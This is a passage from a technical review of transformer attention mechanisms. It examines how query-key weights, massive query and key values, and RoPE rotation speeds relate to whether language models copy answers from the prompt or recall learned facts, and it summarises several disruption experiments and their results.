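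*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a similar process in Qwen3-4B-Base. About twenty heads in the middle layers store the class of each example sentence at its label. About ninety later heads match the new sentence's class with these stored classes and copy the corresponding labels.

A knowledge conflict is different because "Warsaw" is not in the prompt, so no head can attend to it. A head that recalls the capital has to attend to "Poland", or to a later position that already contains information about Poland, while a head that copies attends to "London". M therefore helps determine where both kinds of head attend. Attention to "London" is also ambiguous, because the head may promote or suppress the word, and the rest of the model may outweigh the head.

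Apart from experiments on unusually large query and key values, which the next section describes, the closest thing to an edit of M in this setting is a method called SEKA. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, use it to increase attention to words that a user has marked. They first record a head's keys for the same text with and without a relevant question. A singular value decomposition of the covariance between the two sets gives the key directions most associated with relevance. If Π is the projection onto these directions and g sets the strength, the main part of the edit changes the key k of a marked word to k + gΠk. Leaving rotary encoding aside, this is equivalent to replacing M for that word with

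M + g W_Q^T Π W_K.

SEKA did better than earlier steering methods on a benchmark of knowledge conflicts. This shows that changing the keys along a few directions can affect whether a model uses the prompt or its learned facts. But the directions come from the covariance of the keys rather than the decomposition of M, and the user decides in advance which words should get more attention.

The most accurate detector of an answer's source also uses activations. Kahardipraja and colleagues measured how strongly each retrieval head writes the first token of an answer and trained a linear classifier on these measurements. In Llama-3.1-8B, a copied answer scored higher than a recalled one in 95 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent by chance. They also used the same heads' attention weights to locate the copied word, and were correct 97 percent of the time. The classifier relies on what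 the heads write for a particular prompt, which depends on their output-value products as well as on M.

No study published by early December 2026 appears to use the components of M to predict whether an answer is learned or copied. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) comes close in one respect, using a spectral measure to pick out four heads that attend to an earlier codeword 42 to 95 times as strongly as they would under uniform attention. But it does not compare copied answers with recalled ones. Franco and colleagues can split the attention in a single prompt into contributions from components of M, but they have not applied their method to knowledge conflicts.

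Their method would suit a direct test. Researchers could give one model a set of false statements and vary the wording of the question so that the model sometimes copies and sometimes recalls. They could then train a classifier to distinguish the two from the components' contributions, using some kinds of facts for training and others for testing. To show that the components add something, it would have to outperform both a classifier that uses only the attention weights and one that uses randomly rotated components. Deleting the most predictive components from M should then switch the answers without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

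## Large query and key values and the use of context

M affects attention only through queries and keys, so changing these vectors is close to editing M. Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) found in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* that a few coordinates of the queries and keys are far larger than the others in many language models, while the value vectors have no such pattern. When they disrupted these coordinates, models could barely use information in the prompt but still answered most factual questions. This result would tie the leading components of M to copying only if the disruption harms copying in particular and the large coordinates come from M.

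### Definition, disruption and control

Jin and colleagues measure the size of each coordinate of a head's queries as the square root of the sum of its squared values over all the tokens of a prompt. They call this size a massive value if it is more than five times the average over the head's coordinates. If a head has 63 coordinates of size 1 and one of size 6, the average is about 1.08 and the cutoff is about 5.4, so the coordinate of size 6 qualifies. They define massive values for keys the same way.

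Massive values tend to occur at similar coordinates in different heads. Jin and colleagues found them in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models, which use RoPE, but not in GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT or Jamba, which do not.

They disrupted them as follows:

1. While the model processes the prompt, find the highest coordinate of each head's query at each token and replace it with the average of all the query values.
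2. Do the same for the keys.
3. Change nothing while the model generates its answer, because disrupting this phase too would damage its basic ability to produce text.

Replacing the coordinates with zero or with the minimum had similar effects. The formula selects the highest value rather than applying the threshold of five, so it could miss a massive coordinate whose values are negative.

As a control, they replaced the smallest coordinates instead, up to 20 at a time, and accuracy hardly changed. But replacing a value near zero with an average that is probably also near zero barely alters a query, so the control shows that a large change does more harm than a small one. A better control would change other coordinates by enough to disturb the attention scores as much as replacing the largest ones does.

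The table gives the results for Llama3-8B, in percent. GSM8K and AQUA-RAT are sets of mathematics problems. In IMDB, the model has to say whether a film review is positive or negative, and in passkey retrieval it has to find a number hidden in filler text. The last five tasks are yes/no or true/false questions about facts. The guessing scores are calculated as if all the options were equally common.

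| Task | Intact | Massive values disrupted | Control | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.9 | 4.0 | 77.4 | near 0 |
| AQUA-RAT | 53.5 | 9.7 | 53.9 | 20 |
| Passkey, shortest prompts | 100 | 9 | 100 | near 0 |
| Passkey, longer prompts | 100 | 0 | 100 | near 0 |
| IMDB | 95.4 | 11.0 | 95.4 | 50 |
| Cities | 99.4 | 88.2 | 99.4 | 50 |
| Sports | 95.0 | 74.5 | 94.5 | 50 |
| Art | 93.5 | 64.0 | 93.0 | 50 |
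| Technology | 92.5 | 74.9 | 92.5 | 50 |
| Celebrities | 95.0 | 73.0 | 95.5 | 50 |

Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results. Their accuracy on GSM8K fell to about 15 percent, and on cities to 76 and 82 percent.

### How selective the damage is

The disruption also did substantial harm to factual answers, though the drop in raw accuracy understates it because some answers can be guessed correctly. On cities, Llama3-8B lost 11 percentage points, which is 23 percent of its accuracy above chance. It lost 68 percent of its accuracy above chance on art, and between 41 and 49 percent on the other three topics.

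The contextual tasks also require more steps. Suppose the disruption makes every step fail 40 percent of the time, whether the step uses the prompt or memory. A model that guesses after a failure would answer 80 percent of one-step yes/no questions correctly. But it would solve only 8 percent of five-step mathematics problems, and retrieve only 5 percent of six-digit passkeys if each digit is a step. Damage that affects the use of context and memory equally could produce a gap much like the one in the table.

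However, guessing and extra steps do not fully explain the drops in accuracy. IMDB has only two possible answers, yet accuracy fell to 11 percent. On Jin and colleagues' short puzzles with three options, such as how A compares with C if A > B and B > C, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 77 to 3 percent. A model that had lost the relevant information and guessed would have scored higher, so the models must often have failed to give a valid answer at all.

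The published outputs support this. When asked to classify a review, a disrupted Gemma2-9B replied that the user seemed to be exploring the idea of making a movie. Qwen proposed a scene for a story involving Lena, Stockholm and Ingmar Bergman, all mentioned in one of the reviews. Qwen had apparently lost the instruction but kept some of the review's content.

The disruption also raised Llama3-8B's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 8.4 to 112.6 on the film reviews and from 4.2 to 8.4 on GSM8K. The published perplexities cover only contextual tasks, so they do not show whether perplexity rose less on the factual prompts.

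A knowledge conflict gives better evidence of a selective effect, because the question is the same whether the model answers from the prompt or from what it learned in training. The prompt contains the false statement that New York has become a city in the United Kingdom, followed by the question of whether it is still a city in the United States. With the learned answer counted as correct, intact models were right about half the time, and disrupted models did clearly better. General damage would not normally improve accuracy, so the false statement had probably lost some of its influence.

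Jin and colleagues also compared ways of compressing a model by storing its numbers less precisely. GPTQ, which does not protect massive values, reduced accuracy on mathematics to about 75 percent of its original level but largely preserved factual answers. AWQ and SmoothQuant, which protect them, preserved both. These results fit the same account, but the methods differ in other ways, and the mathematics problems again need more steps than the factual questions.

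### Why slow rotations attract large values

Let a and b be the lengths of the query and key within one pair of coordinates, φ the angle between them at distance zero, and θ the pair's rotation per token under RoPE. At a distance of D tokens, the pair contributes

a b cos(φ + θD)

to the score. Since only slow pairs keep this contribution nearly constant over long distances, a head that has to find a word at an unknown distance must rely on them. Training therefore has a reason to make slow pairs large.

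Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma 7B (*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, 2024). In every layer, the slowest-rotating pairs of query and key dimensions had the greatest average length. The value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate, showed no such pattern. Heads that attend purely by position, including a previous-token head, mostly used the fastest pairs. Barbero and colleagues suspect that the slow pairs carry information about meaning.

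A small experiment shows that RoPE can cause the preference. In *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, Chiang and Yogatama (2025) trained sets of queries, keys and values so that each query would retrieve its own value from a random selection. The fast coordinates became small, and removing them hardly mattered, but only with RoPE. This is stronger evidence than the absence of massive values in GPT-2 and OPT, because those models differ from Llama in many other ways.

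A general preference for slow pairs does not explain why only a few become so large. In *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026) propose that the largest values form in the pair whose cosine varies most over the training length. They calculate that this pair makes about 0.58 of a full turn over that length. For Llama-2, their formula gives pair 49 of 64, and the measured average was 53.5. In small models they trained, the large values were absent after the first pass through the data but visible by the sixth. The location of these values changed with the training length and with the base number that sets RoPE's speeds.

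Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, independently found large values in pairs that never complete a turn within the context length. In Llama-2-7B, these slow pairs make up 28 percent of all pairs but include 95 percent of the 1,242 pairs with large average keys.

Oka and colleagues also removed the rotation from the slowest quarter of the pairs in Llama-3. The model's perplexity stayed at 2.29, and they concluded that these pairs contribute little. But in this model, those pairs rotate by less than 13 degrees over the test's 4,096 tokens, so removing the rotation would change little even if the pairs were essential.

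Removing the coordinates themselves is a more direct test. Chiang and Yogatama gave models 20 documents and a question that one of them answers, then masked query coordinates in the heads that attend most to the documents. Masking the 32 slowest of 128 coordinates reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 54.1 to 15.2 percent, while masking the 32 fastest left it at 53.4 percent. With only the 16 slowest masked, accuracy was 13.8 percent when the answer was in the first document and 52.0 percent when it was in the last, closest to the question. The slow coordinates therefore seem to matter mainly over long distances.

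Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, repeated the test with a random code hidden in the text of a book, so no model could have memorised the answer. Setting the 32 slowest coordinates to zero in the heads that attend to the code reduced recall from 1.00 to 0.18. Setting 32 random coordinates to zero in those heads reduced recall only to 0.98, and setting the slow coordinates to zero in other heads in the same layers had no effect.

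These results show that long-distance copying depends on slow coordinates, but they do not rule out that recall of facts does too. When Chiang and Yogatama masked the 32 slowest coordinates in Qwen2.5-7B, its accuracy fell to 0.6 percent. A model of this size could probably answer more of the questions than that without any documents, so the masking may have disrupted its recall.

### Large values that carry no content

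A massive value can affect attention without encoding anything about its token. Jonasson examined an attention head in Phi-1, a small language model. The head's largest pair contributes about −35 to the average score at distance zero, and its contribution is negative for almost every token. Over short distances the contribution is also nearly constant, so it mostly cancels out in the softmax. At longer distances, the pair stops the head from attending to tokens where the contributions of faster pairs happen to line up again.

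Only two of more than 800 tokens in the example, the start token and the first line break, had keys that gave a positive contribution. These two tokens received much of the head's attention and so acted as attention sinks. Barbero and colleagues describe something similar in a Gemma head that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the start token. They believe the head uses a large slow pair to attend to the start token.

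Disrupting massive values could therefore make heads collect irrelevant information when they would normally attend to a sink. This might do more harm in long prompts. Within about 50 tokens, removing the large pair from Jonasson's head only shifts the average scores by a constant, apart from the effect on the sinks. The statements about cities are one sentence long, whereas film reviews and passkey prompts are much longer. But accuracy also collapsed on the three-option puzzles, which are short, so prompt length cannot be the whole explanation.

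### A model without position encoding

If massive values matter mainly because of RoPE, a model that no longer uses RoPE should depend on them less. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) presents DroPE, a method that removes the position encoding after pretraining. A 2026 informal replication of Jin and colleagues' experiment compared the original Llama-2-7B with a DroPE version that was trained further to adjust to the change.

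The DroPE version had 39 percent fewer massive values in its queries and 11 percent fewer in its keys. The replication then replaced the largest coordinate in each head with the average. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Original, intact | Original, disrupted | DroPE, intact | DroPE, disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| IMDB | 44 | 5 | 30 | 15 |
| Cities | 89.5 | 57.5 | 79 | 88.5 |
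| Sports | 60 | 52 | 73 | 67 |

In the original model, passkey retrieval collapsed as before, but accuracy on cities also lost 81 percent of its margin above chance (50 percent). The replication therefore confirms that the disruption is harmful but gives little support to the claim that it leaves factual knowledge intact. The IMDB results are hard to interpret because both models scored below 50 percent even without the disruption.

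The DroPE version retrieved 60 percent of passkeys with or without the disruption. It still found numbers in the prompt without its largest query and key coordinates, so massive values are not necessary for copying in general. This evidence is limited because the test used only 20 passkey prompts and the intact DroPE version was already much less accurate than the original. GPT-2 also supports this conclusion, because it lacks massive values but still has induction heads and copies names from its prompt.

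The DroPE version still depended on massive values. Setting them to zero raised its perplexity on sample texts from 1.5 to 22.7, and raised the original model's from 1.3 to about 1,500. Setting the same number of random coordinates to zero had almost no effect in either model. The size of the increase in the original model suggests that it had lost much more than its ability to copy.

### From a large coordinate to a component of M

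A massive value may correspond to a leading component of M. At distance zero, M is the sum of the terms q_i k_i^T, where q_i and k_i are the i-th rows of W_Q and W_K. Setting coordinate i of the queries and keys to zero at every token removes the i-th term from M for that prompt. On its own, this term has one nonzero singular value, the length of q_i times the length of k_i. If both rows are long and each is nearly at right angles to the other rows of its matrix, the term will be close to a leading component of M.

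Take a head with 64 coordinates, and suppose that the rows of W_Q are at right angles to one another, as are the rows of W_K. At least three different arrangements can give the first coordinate a size of 6 in both queries and keys while the others have a size of 1:

- **Long rows.** The rows q_1 and k_1 have length 6, the other rows have length 1, and the token vectors vary equally in all directions. M then has one singular value of 36 and 63 singular values of 1. The large component holds 95 percent of the total squared singular values.
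- **A direction common to all tokens.** All the rows have length 1, but every token vector has a component of 6 along both q_1 and k_1. All 64 singular values of M are then 1.
- **A bias.** All the rows have length 1, and the bias vectors add 6 to the first coordinate of every query and key. M does not include the biases, so its singular values are again all 1.

If the large coordinate comes from a common direction or a bias, it adds 36 to every score at distance zero. Softmax would cancel this constant without RoPE, but with RoPE the contribution at distance D is 36 cos(θD) if the other coordinate in the pair is zero. This raises the scores at some distances more than at others, regardless of what the tokens mean. Massive values can therefore influence attention even when M has no dominant component.

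We can infer even less about M from a massive value in the queries alone, because compensating changes to W_Q and W_K can make the query coordinates massive and the key coordinates small without changing any score.

Chiang and Yogatama found that the rows of W_Q generally get larger towards the slow coordinates in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B. But the trend is gradual, is averaged over heads, and covers only the query side. Bayram found that a coordinate's rotation speed, rather than the size of its row in W_Q, determined whether it was important for retrieval.

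Evidence also suggests that queries and keys have large parts common to all tokens. In Jonasson's analysis, the larger a pair was on average, the less its direction varied between tokens. Llama-2 has no query or key biases, so its massive values must come from its weights acting on the token vectors. Phi-1 has these biases, which could contribute to its large values.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, separated the weights from the activations more directly. They studied heads that attend to the token a fixed distance back, such as previous-token heads, in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each head, they stacked the pre-RoPE queries of all tokens in a prompt into one matrix and the keys into another, and computed the singular values of each. In every model, the largest component held on average more than 90 percent of the total squared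 singular values for the queries, the keys or both. These matrices were almost rank-one, although W_Q, W_K and the incoming token vectors all had much higher rank.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the large query and key values in the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B to large biases. In Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B, they trace the large values to a direction that the token vectors share and that W_Q and W_K strongly amplify. The heads kept their attention patterns when the prompt was random tokens, as expected if their queries and keys depend little on content.

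This shows that queries and keys can be strongly concentrated without equally concentrated weights, but it does not show where massive values come from. The heads Cheng and colleagues studied rely mainly on fast and medium rotations, whereas massive values usually occur in slow pairs. None of these studies compares massive coordinates with the singular vectors of M. A comparison would need to check whether the directions q_i and k_i of a massive coordinate match a leading pair u_1 and v_1, and whether the coordinate stays massive after subtracting the average query and key.
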